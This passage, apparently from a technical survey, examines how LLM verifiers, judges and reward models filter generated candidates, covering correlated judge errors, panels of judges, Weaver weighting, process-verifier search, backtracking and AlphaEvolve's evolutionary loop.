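Best-of-N has no threshold, so if all the candidates come from one generator, raising every score by the same amount doesn't change which one it selects. But if the pool mixes candidates from two generators, the stronger generator's wrong answers might outscore the weaker one's correct answers.

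### Which errors do judges miss?

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges that write out their reasoning and then call a solution correct or incorrect. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each acted as both generator and judge on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text.

To measure how much the generator matters, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer from each generator for each problem. The judges therefore saw every generator's mistakes on the same problems, so differences between problems are unlikely to explain the effect.

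In all three subjects, nearly all the judges accepted a larger share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, for example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The judges also accepted more of the correct solutions from stronger generators, but the increase was small.

Greater leniency towards strong generators can't explain all of this. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, a pass would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.2 (1/0.83). For Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the factor would be at least 2.2 if the judge accepted at least 70% of the correct ones, as most judges did. These judges also give a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

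Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in individual solutions. In their examples, a strong generator might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole solution looks sound. A weak generator's wrong solution was more likely to contradict itself, and the judge could notice the contradiction. A few chosen examples can't show how common each kind of error is.

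Harder problems also lead judges to reject more correct solutions, but there is no clear trend in how many wrong ones they accept. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct solution because the answers differ.

A better judge doesn't always fix this. Zhou and colleagues scored judges by averaging the share of correct solutions they accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On medium-difficulty problems, the score rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%.

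Filtering helps weak and medium generators most. On one group of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. This is a favourable example. Over whole subjects, the filter typically closed about a third of the gap between a weak and a strong model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, filtering added at most about ten points at any level of difficulty, and using GPT-4o as the judge instead of the small Qwen2.5-7B made little difference. Generators and judges have improved since, so the exact figures are out of date.

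Error rates measured on artificial mistakes can be a particularly poor guide to how a verifier handles real ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, reports that a language model checking MATH-500 answers had a false-positive rate of 33.6%. The rate for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, was only 2.0%, but researchers had made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AceMath-7B-RM was much stricter and rejected 39.2% of correct answers. Even so, the 2.0% rate shouldn't be expected to hold for the mistakes that a good generator makes by itself.

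### Survivors are harder to judge

A filter also changes which candidates the next filter receives. Wrong candidates that pass one check are more likely than other wrong candidates to be hard to detect. If the next filter has similar weaknesses, it will accept a larger share of them than its test results suggest.

An invented example has 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates. Twenty of the wrong ones contain a mistake that none of the filters can detect, so every filter accepts them. Each filter accepts each of the other 80 with a probability of 10%. Each filter also accepts 70% of the correct candidates, independently of the other filters. Testing any one filter on fresh candidates would give τ = 0.7 and f = 0.28, which looks useful. The table shows what happens when candidates must pass several filters in sequence.

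| Filters passed | Correct candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Share of wrong candidates the latest filter accepted | Share of survivors that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | – | 50% |
| One | 70 | 28 | 28% | 71% |
| Two | 49 | 20.8 | 74% | 70% |
| Three | 34.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 63% |

The second filter makes the result slightly worse and the third makes it much worse, although all three are equally good when tested alone. After the first filter, no filter can catch most of the remaining wrong candidates, so the later filters mainly remove correct ones.

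In the general theory that Han (2026) develops in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a filter, and those with high probabilities are the ones that survive. Another filter helps only if it accepts the surviving correct answers more often than the surviving wrong ones. Its average acceptance rates on unfiltered candidates are not enough to establish this.

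In one of Han's examples, half of the candidates are correct. Each filter accepts all of the correct candidates and would accept 30% of wrong ones that had not yet been filtered. Wrong candidates vary moderately in how likely they are to fool a filter, so the second filter accepts 51% of the wrong ones that reach it, and the third accepts 62%. The next table compares the result with a calculation that treats the filters' errors as independent.

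| Filters passed | Share correct, assuming independent errors | Share correct in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five filters, the calculation that assumes independence predicts about one wrong answer in 400, but the model gives about one in 20. Han's results come from mathematics and simulation, so the table doesn't show how large the effect is in real pipelines. The effect should be largest when all the filters are runs of the same AI model. Filters that use different evidence, like the tests and the scoring model in R2E-Gym, should be less affected.

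Han argues that developers should measure a verifier on the mistakes of the generator it will check. As evidence, Han cites a test of 14 open models, which on average failed to catch 64.5% of their own errors but could catch the same errors when they came from an outside source.

### What should an early stage pass on?

Zheng and colleagues, in their work on the video platform Kuaishou, argue that only the last stage should simply select the candidates it considers best. An earlier stage should rank each item by its value to the user multiplied by the chance that it survives the later stages, because the user gets nothing from a good video that a later stage removes.

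Suppose a user has a 90% chance of liking video A and a 60% chance of liking video B. If the later stages keep A 10% of the time and B 50% of the time, sending A forward has an expected value of 0.09 and sending B forward has an expected value of 0.30. Ranking videos only by the user's chance of liking them still works if the later stages choose at random, or if their chance of keeping a video always rises with the user's chance of liking it.

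The simplest way to train a stage like this is to label an item 1 if the system showed it and the user clicked on it, and 0 otherwise. The model then directly learns the product of the item's chance of being shown and its chance of being clicked once shown. This treats an item's chance of survival as independent of the other items in the pool, which isn't strictly true. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Kuaishou, report consistent gains from a more detailed version, which the company tested on live users and deployed.

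Labels for generated answers need more care because there may be no user clicks to show how good an answer is. If the labels come only from the pipeline's own final verifier, the early stage will learn to pass on whatever that verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

Changing only the early filter can make a visible difference. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a pipeline like R2E-Gym's on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. An agent produced 16 patches per issue, and a scoring model kept half of them for testing. The scoring model's ratings also determined the final choice.

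The researchers replaced the first scoring step with a filter that reads the agent's internal states, the numbers the model computes while it writes. The filter compares these states with records of 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs from training. With the agent DeepSWE-Preview, the share of issues solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, only four more issues. The scoring model now had only half of the patches to read, so all the checking together used about 392,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per issue, down from about 1,035,000.

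They also tried four scoring models with different agents, using each model for both the first filter and the final choice. AgentPRM did best on DeepSWE-Preview's patches, at 59.8%. On the R2E-Gym agent's patches, it tied for last at 46.6% with the model built for that agent, while a model built for DeepSWE-Preview reached 49.7%. A filter's results with one generator are therefore weak evidence of how it will do with another, even one it was built for.

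### Training on the outcome of the whole pipeline

*PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model for an early stage on the pipeline's final outcome. The pipeline solves optimisation problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. One model turns the problem into a mathematical formulation, and another writes a program to solve it. Each stage generates 32 candidates, and a reward model picks one.

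A formulation can be mathematically correct but so complicated that the programs based on it fail. An ordinary reward model might still give it a high score. Fan and colleagues create their training labels as follows:

1. Generate several formulations for each training problem.
2. Write several programs from each formulation, run them and check the results, against a reference answer where there is one.
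3. Label a program good if its result passes the check.
4. Label a formulation good if at least one of its programs is good.
5. Train one reward model to prefer good formulations to bad ones, and another to do the same for programs.

Fan and colleagues kept the generators fixed and tested two combinations of reward models, each with and without the new training. The table shows accuracy on four sets of problems.

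| Problem set | Number of problems | No selection | Reward models as released | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 100 | 9% | 11%, 13% | 13%, 16% |
| ComplexOR | 19 | 11% | 16%, 5% | 11%, 11% |
| NL4Opt | 100 | 39% | 44%, 49% | 50%, 49% |
| NLP4LP | 65 | 9% | 11%, 8% | 12%, 13% |

The new training raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. No difference is larger than six percentage points, and on ComplexOR one problem accounts for five points. The reward models may also have improved simply because the new training showed them more optimisation problems. Separating the two explanations would require training a reward model on the same number of formulations, with labels for the formulation alone.

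The labels also mark a formulation as good whether one of its programs works or all of them do. But the pipeline has to use an imperfect reward model to pick one program, and it will succeed far more often if most of them work. The share of programs that work would be a more useful label.

Fan and colleagues also tested each of the two reward models alone. On NL4Opt, selecting only formulations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, selecting only programs raised it by 9, and selecting both raised it by 11. The gains overlapped, perhaps because a good choice at either stage was enough to solve some problems.

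On school-maths questions from GSM8K, by contrast, where the first model writes a plan and the second a program, selecting at both stages added more than the two separate gains combined. From a starting accuracy of 92.7%, selecting only plans added 1.8 points, selecting only programs added 0.4, and selecting both added 3.6. One possible reason is that better plans give the second reward model more correct programs to choose from. The test compared selection with no selection, so it can't show whether training on the pipeline's outcome was responsible. In both cases, adding up the gains from each stage would have given the wrong figure for the combined gain.

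## Do more judges or more models catch more errors?

A second judge is useful only if it rejects wrong candidates that the first one accepted. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct (p = 0.01) and each of two filters, by itself, accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the results of running 10,000 candidates, 100 of them correct, through both filters in series.

| Filters | Correct candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Precision |
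|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Two with independent errors | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Two, where the second accepts half of the wrong candidates that passed the first | 81 | 495 | 14% |
| Two, where the second repeats every verdict of the first | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

An independent second filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by nine, as the first did. The partly overlapping filter multiplies them by only 1.8, and the copy leaves them unchanged.

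### Asking more judges about the same answer

A pipeline can also ask several judges about each candidate and accept it if most of them do. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate a probability q that a single judge call accepts it. With many calls, the majority accepts nearly every candidate with q above one half and rejects nearly every one with q below it. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but reinforces any mistake that most calls make.

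Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that one call accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. Passing the vote multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by Tₖ/Fₖ. Extra calls therefore lower the precision ceiling when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

which means that voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting doesn't change that share, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead has q = 0.6, voting raises their acceptance from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the additional wrong answers accepted.

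Iyengar tested the condition using published verdicts from eight language models on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call used the verdict of a randomly chosen judge, and the pipeline submitted a random answer from those that passed the vote.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
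| Effect on the ceiling | Fell on 61% of questions | Rose on 86% of questions |
| Average ceiling | 72% both times | From 57% to 64% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, so using more judges didn't help. On GPQA, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter, which suggests that only a minority of the judges accepted most wrong answers. The gain from voting on GPQA grew with the number of candidate answers, from 1.2 points with four to 4.8 with 64. A forecast that assumed the judges had the same error rates on every question would have predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 answers.

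This was a test of eight different models. Asking one model nine times would probably help less, because its consistent mistakes would remain.

### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Statisticians describe the overlap between judges by an effective number of votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the judges always err together, their average vote is as noisy as that of

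k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, so no vote could have corrected them. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of the wrong labels on these items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items, so the judges seem to share a bias toward it.

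The overlap was smaller in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten open models judged 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Anyone who treats a unanimous verdict from such a panel as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident in it.

The effective number describes the noise in the average vote, but the chance that the majority is wrong also depends on how accurate the judges are and which items they get wrong together.

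### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using models from different companies avoids shared errors. They used data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

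Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but on HELM, the models' accuracy had a much larger effect. Sharing a company raised a pair's predicted agreement by about 2 percentage points, while moving both models from average accuracy to one standard deviation above average raised it by about 13. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy added 5 points, compared with 7 for sharing a company and 8 for sharing an architecture.

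Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong. Still, replacing a judge with a more accurate one may add less new information than its accuracy suggests.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave the same legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right on 98% of questions. The vote fell far short of that because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

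Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for effective votes. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because an unlikely event makes everyone err in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

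### Do judges favour models like themselves?

Earlier research found that language model judges rate their own outputs too highly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Their measure of similarity starts with how often two models give the same answer, then corrects for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

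similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two independent models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions should agree on 52% of them, with both right on 49% and both making the same mistake on 3%. If they actually agree on 76%, that is 24 points more than expected, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

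Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects. They measured similarity on the multiple-choice versions and had 39 models answer the same questions in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of the correlation is legitimate, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

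In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

A judge can overrate a related model without recognising its style. Kim and colleagues simulated judging by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. The other models got credit for making the same mistakes as the judge and lost marks when they were right and the judge was wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

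In a pipeline with several generators, a judge like this would tend to pick candidates from the generator most similar to it. Neither experiment tested that directly, because both compared models' scores over a whole benchmark rather than having a judge choose among answers to one question.

### Mixing generators

Adding a second generator can raise coverage, but only if it solves tasks that the first one fails. Suppose there are two questions, and model A solves the first 40% of the time and never solves the second. Ten tries from A give an average coverage of 50%. Model B solves only the second question, 20% of the time. Five tries from each model give an average coverage of 80%, although B's average accuracy is half of A's. If B could solve only the first question, replacing half of A's tries with B's would lower coverage slightly.

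Iyengar proves a general version of this for a perfect verifier. Giving some of A's tries to B helps exactly when B does better than A on the tasks A would still fail after using the whole budget. If mixing helps, the first few tries given to B add the most.

Different models mostly fail on the same tasks. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of those problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, the best mix of the two would gain 5 percentage points over the better model alone, but the actual gain was 1.6. Across the pairs that Iyengar tested on MATH and CodeContests, assuming independence overstated the gain from mixing by 2.8 points on average and by about 7 at most.

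Software agents share failures too. Iyengar examined the published results of 175 agent systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 issues that none of the systems solved.

### Can better weighting fix a weak panel?

Averaging verifiers' scores gives a bad verifier as much influence as a good one, and can be worse than using no verifier. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and used the average to pick one of 100 answers to each question. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.4%, compared with 78.0% for a single answer with no selection.

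Their alternative, Weaver, estimates how accurate each verifier is and weights it accordingly. It combines 33 open reward models and judges in these steps:

1. Put each verifier's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then convert them into accept or reject. A few labelled questions help to set the threshold.
2. Drop verifiers that accept too many or too few answers to be informative.
3. Estimate τ and f for each remaining verifier from how often it agrees with the others.
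4. For each answer, start with the overall odds of being correct. Multiply them by τ/f for each verifier that accepts and by (1 − τ)/(1 − f) for each that rejects.
5. Submit the answer with the highest final odds.

The third step needs no labelled answers beyond an estimate of p. If two verifiers' errors are independent, they agree more than chance only because both respond to correctness. The chance that both accept an answer exceeds the product of their separate acceptance rates by

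p(1 − p)(τ₁ − f₁)(τ₂ − f₂).

Three verifiers form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three values of τ − f. For instance, if p = 0.5 and the excesses are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03, the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives τ and f separately. Weaver fits all the pairs at once. It must also assume that most verifiers are better than chance, since a panel that was consistently wrong could show the same pattern of agreement.

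Shared mistakes make verifiers agree more often, so Weaver overestimates their accuracy. They also make Weaver count the same evidence twice. Suppose two identical verifiers with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accept an answer, and a better one with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05 rejects it. Weaver would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 9 twice and divide them by 19, which raises them about fourfold. Counting the identical verifiers once would cut the odds by about half.

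Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that their verifiers' scores have an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04, which they treat as useful diversity. But good verifiers should agree much more, because their scores all depend on correctness. On a pool that is half correct, two verifiers with independent errors, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would have a correlation of 0.64. The low correlation may mean that many of the 33 verifiers provide little information about correctness.

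With 100 answers per question, Weaver reached 93.4% on MATH-500 and 72.1% on GPQA, compared with 83.0% and 47.4% for majority voting. Iyengar used the published Weaver scores to pick the highest-scoring answer from pools of 4 to 64, and got a similar result on MATH-500 (86–93%) but only about 43% on GPQA. Picking a GPQA answer at random would have done about as well, and a single judge call did better, at 46–49%.

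Iyengar doesn't explain why the score selects well on one benchmark and badly on the other. The most likely reason is that on GPQA the answers with the highest scores are often wrong ones that many verifiers mistake for correct. Such answers have more chances to be selected on GPQA, because fewer than 10% of the generator's answers are correct on 37% of its questions, compared with 7% of MATH-500 questions. On 61% of MATH-500 questions, more than 90% of the answers are correct, so even a poor selector would usually pick a correct one.

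This doesn't explain why Saad-Falcon and colleagues got 72.1% on GPQA. Weaver's settings may be part of the reason, because they affect accuracy far more on GPQA than on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of one set from labelled questions, accuracy was 52.0% on GPQA and 88.1% on MATH-500. Keeping all the verifiers also gave 52.0% on GPQA, while MATH-500 stayed at 90.4%. But even these versions beat 43%, so the settings don't resolve the conflict. A team using Weaver on a new task should test it on labelled answers first.

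### Which kinds of diversity help?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared asking one verifier the same question in five ways with asking five different verifiers. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers.

| Verifiers | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| The same model with five prompts | 93.2% | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Five best reward models | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |
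| Best judge | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| The same judge with five prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Five best judges | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

Rewording the prompt lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons and raised it by about one point in the other two. Using five different models raised it every time, by between 1 and 6 points. The researchers used the true answers to choose the best verifiers, so a team without labels should expect worse results. One reward model selected this way did slightly better on MATH-500 than all 33 verifiers combined in Weaver.

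Using different models is therefore better than using different prompts, but models from different companies can still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't remove shared errors. On UltraFeedback, another set of answer comparisons, judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors than judges from different families, but a panel of ten was still worth only 3.4 independent judges.

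Verifiers that use different evidence, like the tests and the scoring model in R2E-Gym, are more likely to make different mistakes. Varying how the generators approach a task can also help. Land's puzzle system, for example, uses text, images and programs.

A team can't tell from product names and public descriptions how much two models' errors overlap. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. To find out whether a second judge is worth adding, a team can collect wrong candidates that the first judge accepted and count how many the second also accepts. It also needs to count how many correct candidates the second judge rejects, because a judge that rejects everything would accept no wrong candidates.

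## What changes when the filter acts during generation?

A filter that acts during generation can stop work on a bad candidate early, but it can also discard a good one before it is finished. In the kennel question, one wrong solution made its mistake in the first line, when it counted a single German Shepherd. One-pass systems score only finished candidates, so they would generate the rest of that solution, up to its answer of 56. A process verifier, which scores unfinished outputs, could reject it after the first line, and the generator could use the remaining compute on another candidate.

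The most common way to use a process verifier is step-level beam search:

1. The generator writes K possible first steps.
2. The process verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b.
3. The generator writes K/b possible next steps for each partial solution that remains, which brings the number back to K.
4. The search repeats the scoring and extending until all b solutions are complete.

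With K = 64 and b = 8, the search generates eight continuations of each surviving partial solution and drops 56 of the 64 results at every step.

### The cost of an early rejection

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the generator gets each step right 90% of the time if the earlier ones are right. A complete solution is then correct with probability 0.9^20, or 12%, and two independent solutions give a coverage of 23%. If the generator instead writes two versions of each step, and a perfect process verifier picks a correct one whenever there is one, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole solution 82% of the time, with about as much generated text as two complete solutions.

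Real process verifiers also reject correct steps. If a verifier rejects 5% of them, a correct 20-step solution survives with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. To keep 90% of such solutions, it could reject no more than about 0.5% of correct steps.

Generating more versions of each step can make up for this, but only if the rejections are independent. The verifier might instead reject every correct version of a step, perhaps because it misjudges the method the problem needs. The table compares these two cases with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions without guidance. In both cases, the guided search keeps one partial solution at a time, and its verifier never accepts a wrong step.

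| Complete solutions, or versions of each step | Repeated sampling (coverage) | Guided, independent rejections | Guided, every correct version rejected at 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 23% | 65% | 29% |
| 4 | 40% | 99% | 36% |
| 8 | 65% | almost 100% | 36% |
| 32 | 98% | almost 100% | 36% |

In the last column, guided search wins with two versions of each step and loses with four or more.

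### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found the same crossover in real models. The generators were two small open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, which the researchers trained further on maths problems. They tested two kinds of process verifier: a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct.

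On GSM8K, search with the process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one complete solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and was about 5 points behind at 32. On the harder MATH problems, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at only four solutions.

The next table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems of increasing difficulty.

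| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Guided search lost most on hard problems, the ones it is supposed to help with. It lost even more when the problems were unfamiliar. Leaving Level 5 problems out of the training data increased the value model's deficit on that level from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

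The comparison favors guided search because it counts only complete solutions. The search generated eight versions of a step for every one it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling.

To find out where the searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the generator finish each partial solution 16 times, and called it valid if any of the endings was right. This test is lenient, since a verifier could reasonably give a low rank to a partial solution that succeeds only once in 16 tries. In between 77% and 89% of the failed searches with the value model, the generator had produced valid partial solutions at some step, but the verifier kept none of them.

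Soft best-of-N chooses among finished candidates partly at random. Choosing which partial solutions to keep in the same way preserved a valid one 3 to 6 percentage points more often on MATH, and up to 12 points more often on unfamiliar problems. These figures are for single selections, so the effect on a complete search is unknown.

They also measured only coverage. A guided search might leave fewer correct candidates in the pool but make them a larger share of it, which would help a weak final selector. With a reliable final check, such as a proof checker, lower coverage means fewer problems solved.

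### Backtracking

Beam search never returns to a step it has dropped. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a search that can go back. The goal is to produce only acceptable outputs, in the same relative proportions as the generator produces them, which is slightly different from finding one correct answer.

With a perfect value model, the search never has to backtrack. It chooses each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the value model's score.

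Small errors in the scores can spoil this. In one of the paper's examples, the generator writes a string of the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it has no c. The value model is correct except that it overrates any string ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the search picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two a's, well within normal variation. In a string of 10,000, it adds 238, almost five standard deviations. Every string is still acceptable, but hardly any look like what the generator would have written.

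In another example, the scores are right but arrive one step late. They can't help choose the current step, but they show whether the last one was a mistake. A search that only moves forward can't use that information.

The paper's algorithm, VGB, moves around the tree of partial outputs at random. From any point it can go back one step, with a weight equal to the current score, or forward to any next step, with a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by its score. (Half the time it stays where it is, which the proof needs.)

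Suppose the current partial output has a score of 0.5, and there are two equally likely next steps with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The weight for going back is 0.5, and the weights for the two next steps are 0.4 and 0.1, so going back is as likely as going forward. If the next steps score only 0.2 and 0.1, which shows that the 0.5 was too high, the forward weights shrink to 0.1 and 0.05, and the chance of going back rises to 77%.

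If an intermediate score is too high, the search moves from the previous point to that one more often, but it also moves back more often. These effects cancel in the long run, so how often the search visits a complete output depends only on the generator's probability for that output and the final check.

The stronger of Rohatgi and colleagues' two main results holds when the final check is exact and every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value. VGB then produces outputs in proportions as close as desired to the correct ones, and errors no longer build up with length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, completing an output of H steps takes about H³ moves, or H² with a small change to the algorithm, compared with H when moving only forward.

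The fixed-factor condition is hard to meet, because a verifier violates it by giving even one partial output a score of zero when that output could still succeed, however accurate its other scores are.

The other result doesn't need an exact final check, and it requires the scores to be accurate only on average over the outputs the pipeline should produce, but its guarantee is much weaker. For 100 steps and an average error factor of 1.1, it guarantees that VGB gives typical good outputs (90% of them, by probability) at least 1/58,000 of the probability they should have. That rules out the exponential losses that can occur in long outputs, but a pipeline would still have to draw many candidates and select among them. The paper also shows that some more natural conditions, such as a small average difference between score and true value, aren't enough for any efficient algorithm.

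The experiments are small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the right distribution of test lengths better than the forward-only method, with an error of 70 against 92, but was no better on the other two measures. The version in the experiments also stops at the first complete output, which saves time but isn't covered by the proofs. These results don't show that backtracking would fix the failures of guided search on long maths problems, where the verifier's errors may be much larger than the theory allows.

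### Loops that build on the winners

A pipeline can also let finished candidates compete and then ask the generator to modify the winners. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, works this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop as follows:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
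2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
3. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
4. A language model proposes edits to the parent. In the 2025 version, the small Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the proposals, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests. Programs that do badly on these don't go on to the harder ones.
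6. The database stores the promising programs with their scores, and the system returns to step 2.

The database has to keep a variety of programs, not just the highest scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea needed for a later one.

For mathematical problems, the evolving program is usually a search method rather than the answer. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds. A single call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

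The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for a method that also extends to larger matrices was 49, from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best previous construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched the best known result on most and improved on several. On one fairly easy problem, many runs with a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars. The researchers think the system is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

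Others have built similar loops. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source one, reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### How a loop finds gaps in its evaluator

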